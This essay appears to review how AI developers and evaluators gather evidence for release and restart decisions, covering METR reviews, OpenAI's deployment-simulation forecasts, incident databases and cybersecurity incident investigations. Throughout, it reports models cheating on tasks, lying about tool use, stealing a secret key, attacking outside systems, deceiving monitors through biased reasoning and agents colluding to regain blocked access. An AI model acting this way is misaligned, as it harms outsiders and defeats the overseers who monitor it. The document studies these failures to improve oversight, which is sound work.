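Reviewers can assess a report better when they also see the evidence behind it. For its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received an unredacted version and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, but said more analysis would improve the report in places.

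METR's review of Anthropic's February claims about automated research exposed a different weakness in the evidence, which came mainly from a survey of 16 of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It relied on the survey because most of its autonomy tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish one strong model from another.

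A survey like this neither stress-tests the model nor samples its behavior. Experienced staff may be excellent judges of a model's limits, but 16 is a small number. Even if the 16 were a random sample and had all given the same answer, as many as 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. One person who had found a better way to use the model would also be enough to show that the others had underestimated it.

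By August, Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer captured improvements. METR, which had access to a private version of the report and much other non-public data, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

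These conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold should come before the danger does, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. The disagreement matters because a company that fails to recognise the crossing won't take the precautions it had planned for that point. Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Relying on a forecast in this way suits an early warning better than waiting for a measured effect.

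METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public can't check most of the reasoning behind this estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions affected them. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it wouldn't necessarily have settled the matter.

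The reviewers had access to much less evidence when they examined Anthropic's argument about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. They could question Anthropic's reasoning from its evidence but could not check the underlying transcripts for anything it had missed. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. In October, Anthropic announced that it would give METR staff much wider access and no longer hold a veto over their reports.

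A respected evaluator's review may also cover less than people assume. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and used five tasks to study what the model could do for AI research. It did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with any Anthropic threshold.

### Four companies at once

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, looked at AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Its aim was to assess the risk of a *rogue deployment*, in which agents keep running without the company's permission or control. Internal use is relevant to this risk because agents inside a developer may have access to its code, computing power and unreleased models.

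According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an automated summary of METR's findings, agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. These three factors resemble those Balesni and colleagues used to analyze scheming. Means refers to ability and motive to propensity, while opportunity depends on access and safeguards.

The same summary gives figures that support very different conclusions. It lists 44 documented incidents, which show what agents have done but not how often they do it. It also reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating, but that rate may not hold in ordinary coding sessions, which might provide far fewer reasons to cheat. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. This is a useful measure of the monitors, but we can infer little from it about a model that waits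 until nobody is watching.

None of these figures alone could establish the probability of a rogue deployment, but together they make it hard to argue that one is impossible. That may be enough for a company deciding whether to tighten its internal controls, because many controls are a small burden compared with the harm of losing track of a capable agent.

### Models that stayed inside

Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The lack of release plans therefore doesn't mean that the model had failed a safety test. Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

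Keeping a model inside the company protects customers from it and stops outsiders from misusing it. It does much less to address most of Anthropic's eight risk pathways, which include a model sabotaging the company's own research and poisoning its future models. Anthropic considers a catastrophe from external use less likely than one from internal use. For these risks, the important decision is whether to let staff start using the model.

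Anthropic reviews models at that point, but according to Mowshowitz the review is much shorter than a full risk report, consists mostly of discussions among senior people and uses evidence mainly from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic released Model 2 first to parts of the company with better controls. This is a sensible way to limit harm while collecting evidence, although a model that can recognise close supervision may behave better under it.

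OpenAI has held models back for reasons involving both kinds of evidence. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI lacked strong enough worst-case evidence that customers couldn't use the model for serious attacks, and nobody had to show that they often would.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. "More" implies a comparison of how often these behaviours occurred, probably on similar tests.

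Such a comparison can be useful even if the tests are unlike ordinary work. If an old model deceives its user in 2% of test tasks and a new one does so in 6% of the same tasks, the developer has a good reason to investigate before release. The developer can't conclude that 6% of customers will be deceived, and it has to check that the old model's rate wasn't lower only because that model was better at recognising the tests.

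A rule that each model must behave at least as well as the last would still be too weak. If a new model failed half as often, but customers gave it five times as many tasks and each failure did twice as much harm, the expected loss would be five times as high. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

*Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes OpenAI's new rules. The company now writes safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Its strongest models continually test the systems that contain them, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The containment tests are meant to find worst cases, while the halt order limits the harm a failure can do before people respond. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

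Staged reviews let a company use each stage to collect evidence for the next. But by the rule of three, 100,000 staff tasks without a failure would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000, which would still allow about 300 failures in 10 million customer tasks. Customers will also ask for things that staff didn't. The review before release therefore needs new stress tests based on what customers might do, as well as the record from internal use.

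### Do release gates need only worst-case evidence?

A simple argument for basing release decisions on worst-case evidence is that checks before release are meant to prevent catastrophes, a single failure may be enough to cause one, and attackers will look for any failure that exists. On this argument, a developer should search for the model's worst behaviour and withhold the model until the search finds nothing serious.

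Withholding a model after a single demonstration works reasonably well when the developer claims that the model lacks an ability. If testers show that a model can design a dangerous weapon, it hardly matters that customers almost never ask for one. The same rule works much less well for alignment. Anthropic has already observed misalignment in its models, so the rule would keep every one of them off the market. To decide which cases are acceptable, the company has to consider how often they occur, how much harm they do and whether people can reverse it.

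Release decisions also involve rates. Because safeguards are imperfect, testers need to know how often the worst attack they find would succeed. Rates are the right evidence for frequent, minor failures too, since these can make a product unacceptable without threatening a catastrophe.

Developers are therefore justified in combining the two kinds of evidence, but they sometimes use a low observed rate where they need an upper bound on something much rarer. Anthropic comes close to doing this when it argues from earlier models about context-dependent misalignment. Suppose a company found no severe misaligned actions in 500 million past sessions, using monitors that would catch half of such actions. The upper bound would be about 1 in 83 million sessions. If the company expected 5 billion sessions in the next year, that bound would still allow about 60 severe actions. Even this bound holds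 only if the new model behaves like the old ones and faces the same conditions.

Google's framework allows the same mistake because it lets the company rely on a model's low propensity for harm. A low rate of past misbehaviour is decent evidence against pervasive propensities, which would probably have appeared by now, but poor evidence against a propensity that depends on a rare opportunity. To address that kind of propensity, Google would need tests that create the opportunity, evidence from training or the model's internals, or safeguards that work even if the propensity exists.

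A threshold also has to stay fixed once the evidence comes in. Anthropic revised its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons in the August report. Mowshowitz accepts that there can be good reasons for such changes, but he expects companies to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to hold back an obviously dangerous model even if it crosses no threshold. If he is right, outsiders can learn more from which models a company has delayed, and why, than from the wording of its thresholds.

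## How well can misbehaviour be forecast before release?

A developer that decides to release a model still has to choose how many people will review alerts from its monitors, how sensitive to make the monitors, and which known faults to fix first. To make these choices, the developer needs a forecast of how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur.

Suppose an agent will handle 1 million tasks a day, and the developer expects its monitor to flag 60 in every 100,000. Staff will then get 600 alerts a day. If each takes 10 minutes to read, that is 100 hours of work, or about 13 people working eight-hour days. If the monitor actually flags 180 in every 100,000, those 13 people will get through only about a third of the alerts, and the developer will have to increase the staff to about 38 or make the monitor less sensitive. The developer needs an estimate of the alert rate to decide how many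 reviewers to hire, and the worst action the agent took in a stress test doesn't provide one.

Support services need a rate for the same reason. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by December 2025, so that is about 1.3 million people a week. A single example would have confirmed that such conversations happen, which nobody doubted, but not how many people have them.

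Engineers can choose which fault to fix first by multiplying each fault's rate by its average harm. A fault that costs users $5 and occurs 200 times in every 100,000 replies does twice as much damage as one that costs $50 and occurs 10 times. A small error in either rate would not change that ranking, but a tenfold error could reverse it.

### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to forecast misbehaviour by replaying real conversations using the new model, called the candidate.

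1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message (the *prefix*) and delete the rest.
2. The candidate writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the AI graders that check each category. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for that category.
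5. After release, they run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

For example, a user might have asked GPT-5.2 to suggest a hotel and then asked what four nights would cost. The researchers would delete GPT-5.2's answer about the cost and have GPT-5.4 answer instead.

A random sample of real conversations contains provoking situations about as often as users create them, so the developer doesn't need to measure q, the share of sessions with provoking conditions. The need to measure q made it hard to convert the log-falsifying agent's stress-test rate into a rate in ordinary use.

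The method simulates only one reply, so it leaves out how users would respond to the new model. Simulating several turns did not produce meaningfully better forecasts in OpenAI's preliminary experiments. The forecast and the later check also use the same graders, which is a more serious limitation. If a grader can't detect some kind of deception, both figures will omit it, and the forecast may still look very accurate.

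### How accurate were the forecasts?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports tests on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content, help with violent crime, and lying about the results of a tool. They left out business accounts, coding agents and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

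The simplest test was whether a forecast correctly predicted that a category of misbehaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 (54%).

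That is a large difference, but it comes from only 13 cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 out of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The researchers also selected the 13 cases by how much the real rate changed, which a developer can't know before release. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts 16 times, but these include small changes, where getting the direction wrong does little damage.

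Predicting the rate itself is harder. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, which is accurate enough for most staffing decisions. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from GPT-5.2. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error, measured by a standard score for probability forecasts, was no lower.

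| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These rates are per 100,000 replies. The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. With it, OpenAI would have expected a threefold increase that it would have missed by assuming no change. The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, reaching 21 times the predicted rate. A developer expecting 10 million replies would have planned for 170 cases and got about 3,500.

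The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. It did worse in those 9 because there was little change to detect and the simulation has some bias of its own. Some of that bias should cancel if the developer also runs the old model through the same simulation and compares the two simulated rates.

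The forecasts were useful for deciding which faults to fix first, in that they correctly identified the five most common categories, but the rates from GPT-5.2 identified the same five. Calculator hacking was forecast to rank 19th out of 20 and actually ranked eighth, so engineers who followed the forecast would probably have left it alone.

### Why the large errors happened

A forecast can go wrong because users ask the new model for different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations. Any error that remained had to come from the environment, and most of the largest errors did. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause of the environment errors was software that generated replies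 differently from the real product, which they say they have since fixed.

This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulator more easily than they can predict what users will want. But the 2.5-fold figure is a calculation about one release. A developer using the method now should allow for an occasional error of tenfold or more, perhaps by having extra reviewers available at short notice.

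Even a perfect forecast can go out of date. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. Reviewers therefore need to replace the forecast with observed counts as soon as they have them.

OpenAI registered its first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved the simulator and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the real rates. The first set did not clearly beat the rate estimates based on challenging prompts (p = 0.13). The second set did (p = 0.006), but this result weakened to p = 0.047 when OpenAI, having looked at the real rates, corrected two errors in the figures it was comparing against. The evidence that the method works is therefore stronger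 than the evidence that it worked before release.

The audit for new faults has had only one real success. Researchers found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so this result is weak evidence of the audit's ability to find rare faults. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, expects some unknown faults to appear only after release and describes using AI models to find them from users' reactions.

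### Can models tell that it is a simulation?

Evaluation awareness could make a forecast too optimistic. To measure it, OpenAI showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to separate instances of the same model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The instances classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

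The tests were easy to recognise because many contained exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the detectors mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also examined GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test samples, depending on the type of test, it explicitly reasoned that someone was testing its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about graders or oversight more generally in 62% to 76% of alignment-test samples and 0.12% of real conversations. These differences are a good reason not to use rates from staged alignment tests as forecasts.

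Li and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether a transcript was real depended partly on which model had written it, which complicates measuring this awareness. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use, and which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores. The effect remained even when another model regenerated as many as nine of the final messages. This probably matters little when OpenAI replays one of its models' conversations using another of its models, but it matters more to an outside auditor who replays one company's conversations using another company's model.

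### Forecasting for agents

Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and databases, and letting an unreleased model repeat those calls on live systems risks causing the harm the developer is trying to forecast. OpenAI instead uses another AI model to simulate the tools' responses.

OpenAI tested this tool simulator on about 120,000 coding sessions by its employees. It gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then had to pick the real session from a pair. It wrongly picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the judge was wrong 11.6% of the time.

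OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to a newer model. OpenAI ran Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

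Astra's rate was therefore about 63 per 100,000 tasks. With only 34 flags, the 95% interval is wide, from about 43 to 88, but the estimate is still far more useful for planning than the results of OpenAI's stress tests. In one of those tests, the models faced extremely hard hacking problems with a forbidden shortcut available. Sol made a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of attempts and Astra in none. Neither figure would be a sensible estimate of the alert rate in ordinary coding. OpenAI also warns against treating the rate from its own staff's tasks as a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the model differently.

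Astra's rate may be too low because its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only the tasks where the models had written down their awareness.

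The second reason is that the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the apparent improvement might therefore reflect misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. This is a bigger worry for deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake, than for highly destructive actions, which OpenAI thinks a monitor could often catch from the actions alone.

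### What outside auditors can do

Auditors outside a company usually can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. OpenAI tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to make public. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat prefixes were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two OpenAI models would do better in a category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

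An auditor with old public data could tell a common fault from a rare one, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models had it more often. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that forecast errors were about 37 times as large for faults linked to agents' work, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for other faults. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting.

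Auditors also usually can't read a model's raw reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader can hardly detect concealed uncertainty without some evidence that the model was uncertain.

Anyone can use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four developers and asked an OpenAI model to judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that stages scenarios to find high-stakes misalignment, the two rankings were almost identical. One explanation is that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous propensities. Another, which Sheahan and Carroll describe as more cautious, is that common minor failures may account for much of a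 model's Petri score. If the second explanation is right, a good average score on a stress test is weaker evidence about high-stakes behaviour than it seems.

### Failures too rare for the sample

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a random sample of 1 million contains at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The simulation would therefore miss the failure about 90% of the time, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten cases daily. If a case did appear in the sample, the audit would still have to detect it. In a calculation about its audit of real conversations, OpenAI assumed the audit would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if the sample contained at least ten examples. Researchers would need a sample of 100 million conversations to expect ten examples of this failure.

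OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to stress tests. Extrapolating from near misses can estimate the rates of somewhat rarer failures, but with larger errors. Replaying more old conversations wouldn't help much if the failure depends on an ability the old model lacked. For example, if a new agent is the first that can run a company's payroll, users will have given its predecessor few payroll tasks to replay.

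### What incident databases add

After release, failures that no sample contained may appear in public incident databases. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect them mostly from news reports. Each confirmed case shows that a type of failure can happen, and its details may help engineers find a fault they had not thought to look for. If the reports are accurate and the compilers have removed duplicates, the total is also a minimum for the harm that has occurred.

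These databases lack a denominator. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the number of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. A rising count could reflect an increase in any of the three.

They tried to separate these factors for chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, only one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. They then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to work out how many such conversations took place in the United States. Conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Those with a harmful reply rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell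 from about 60% to 33%.

A crisis service needs to know that the total grew, while engineers judging whether safeguards had improved need the share. Both figures are imprecise, because Mengesha and colleagues had to assume that other companies' users and chatbots resembled OpenAI's. Allowing for the uncertainty, they estimated a probability of about 59% that use had grown while harm per use had fallen. They could not classify the trend in cyberattacks, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

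OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report*, its monitor's entry on Anthropic's August risk report, shows another problem with counting. The entry classifies the news as an "AI Hazard" because no harm had occurred but the model could plausibly lead to some. An AI system wrote both the classification and the summary. According to the summary, Anthropic was withholding Model 2 because of concerns about misalignment and cybersecurity, although Anthropic told Axios that it never intended to release the model. A count that combined hazards and incidents would add one for this report, just as it would for a death, but nothing for a company that published nothing about its risks.

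Incident counts also depend on who reports them. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, so the count could drop sharply if one or two of them lost interest. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 incidents, warns that databases built on media coverage give too much weight to large, English-speaking companies.

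Some researchers look for incidents that never reach the news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched for real cases of scheming in transcripts people had posted online, because the behaviour seen in scheming tests may not occur in real use. The Loss of Control Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). The increase is a good reason to read the new cases, but it doesn't show that agents became twice as likely to misbehave, because people may have been using them more or posting more of their transcripts.

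Developers could answer much of this question because they know how many sessions they run and can examine their own records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders can't analyse incidents while the data stay inside the company. European law now requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators, but regulators don't have to publish the reports. If developers published their number of sessions, their confirmed incidents and the share of sessions their monitors read, outsiders would have most of what they need to estimate an incident rate.

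## After a serious incident, what needs to be measured?

Estimating an incident rate can take months, but a developer whose model has just broken into another company's computers has to decide within hours whether to pause training. That decision needs very little evidence. Suppose a two-week pause costs $100 million and another break-in would cost $5 billion. If pausing would prevent the break-in, it is worth the cost whenever the chance of another break-in during those two weeks is above 2%. After one break-in with an unknown cause, few engineers could honestly put the chance lower than that, so the one incident is enough evidence to pause.

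Restarting the model takes much more evidence than pausing it. The developer needs to know what caused the incident, how often the same conditions will recur, and whether the fix works under them. A pause without further incidents is no evidence about any of this, because the model wasn't running.

### One model, two incidents

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in two separate cybersecurity tests. In one, which was among the incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating, the model had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's computers. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It published malicious software on a public site, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic eventually found four incidents of this general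 kind, covering seven test runs and four models.

The UK AI Security Institute ran the other test. In July 2026, according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it.

In both cases, the model wrote in its reasoning that its targets were part of a simulation. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and described its incidents as closer to operational failures. It had changed its view by September, after researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased in a way that let it carry on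 with the task. A developer that had acted only on the July explanation could have corrected the network settings and left the model's behaviour unchanged.

### Turning one event into a rate

Investigators can't get a rate from one transcript, but they can resume the model partway through it, change something the model has seen, and count how often it still goes ahead in repeated runs. When Anthropic added evidence that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real more often, rising from about 11% to 88% of reruns, but it continued about as often as before. When it received an unambiguous message that it was on the public internet, it always dropped its original plan, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

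The UK researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model reads when it resumes a long task. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%).

Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In one of the other incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. Someone who read only the original transcript might have wrongly concluded that the model stops once it knows its target is real.

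The other method is to build new scenarios that resemble the incident and run models through them from the beginning. Anthropic reports rates from 150 runs. The UK institute ran each model through its 100 scenarios two to five times, for a total of 200 to 500 runs per model. Four models appear in both sets of results.

| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
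|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |

Both investigations found that Mythos 5 was by far the worst of these four models, so that finding seems solid. Their figures for its successors differ by a factor of 30 or more, partly because Anthropic counted faking an identity or deceiving a person as severe harm, while the UK figures cover only the last stage of an attack. The scenarios also differed. Even after a thorough investigation, nobody could give a single number for how often Mythos 5.1 behaves this way.

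The low rates also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery in 500 runs, but its reasoning rarely mentioned that the attack was out of bounds and mostly cited practical obstacles, which a more capable model might overcome. OpenAI's next two models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted delivery in 7% and 32% of runs. The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the model's limit on text length before the planned end.

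All of these are stress-test rates. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions that produced them, such as an impossible task with unclear limits, arise in real use. Its searches of old transcripts offer a rough check. The first covered about 141,000 cybersecurity runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found six of the seven bad runs, or 1 in 23,500. A later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed all seven, or 1 in 69 million. The same few events can therefore support either of these rates or, for Mythos 5 in a reconstruction, 82%. The 1 in 69 million rate is of little use for deciding whether to resume cybersecurity tests, because most of those transcripts came from work where a similar attack was very unlikely.

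### Did the models think it was all simulated?

Evaluation awareness could make these rates too high or too low. In Anthropic's reconstruction, every run in which Mythos 5 did severe harm included a statement that the situation was fake. In 76% of these runs, the model treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the rest it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. Since the environment really was simulated, the 82% rate may be too high.

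The size of the problem varies by model. In 89% of the UK runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tools were returning fabricated results. It made no such statement in about 33 of its 300 runs, and its overall attack rate of 32% is possible whether it attacked in all of those 33 or in none. The attack rate is therefore very weak evidence of what Astra would do if it believed its surroundings were real. Mythos 5 made such statements in fewer than 10% of runs and raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2%, so its 60% attack rate is harder to attribute to a belief that its surroundings were fake.

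It would be a mistake to throw out every run in which a model thought it was in a simulation. The models in the real incidents often thought so too, and they were wrong. For this kind of failure:

rate of harm in real settings = P(the model wrongly decides the setting is simulated) × P(it attacks, given that belief)

A simulated test can measure only how often a model attacks when it believes it is in a simulation. Estimating how often it mistakes a real setting for a simulation takes evidence from a real setting. Anthropic had some because its unreleased model spent a long time during its incident deciding whether the internet was real. When researchers replayed that part of the incident, the model wrongly decided 75% of the time that the internet was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a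 simulation, which seems right for a decision about restarting.

### Cause and fix

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it did find a likely contributor. The final version was trained without some tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish, partly because staff found that version more usable. A branch trained with more tasks of this kind scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

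When a model fails often in a reconstruction, a fix can be tested with relatively few reruns. If a model failed 82% of the time before retraining and then passed all of 100 independent reruns, the rule of three would put its new failure rate in those conditions below about 3%. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 still fail far more often than that in Anthropic's reconstruction, so their training has reduced the problem but not solved it.

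One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, catch these behaviours reliably. It also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Isolation is the fix that depends least on knowing how the model will behave, but the developer has to show that it works.

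### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI had already learned how easily a restart can fail. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research describe what happened in the days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal server that supplied them with software. On 4 July their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused several evaluations, worked on the vulnerability and switched to a fresh copy of the server, which erased the messages agents had been leaving each other there. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. By the next afternoon, new agents were exchanging messages through the server again, and within a week some had regained administrator access.

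OpenAI had dealt with one vulnerability, but the conditions that led agents to look for it remained. The agents were taking a hacking test whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved in the permitted way. Agents stuck on such a task searched for ways to cheat, and the shared server let them find each other.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used the main message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the test was scored. If there were 30,000 agents, about 2.3% joined. That rate would be a poor forecast for the next test because the agents weren't acting independently. One agent posted working login details and later found a way to extract files, another reproduced the method and shared it, and hundreds followed. Over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part. Statistically,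 this is closer to one event than to 700, and even 30,000 clean runs by properly isolated agents would be weak evidence of what the same agents would do together.

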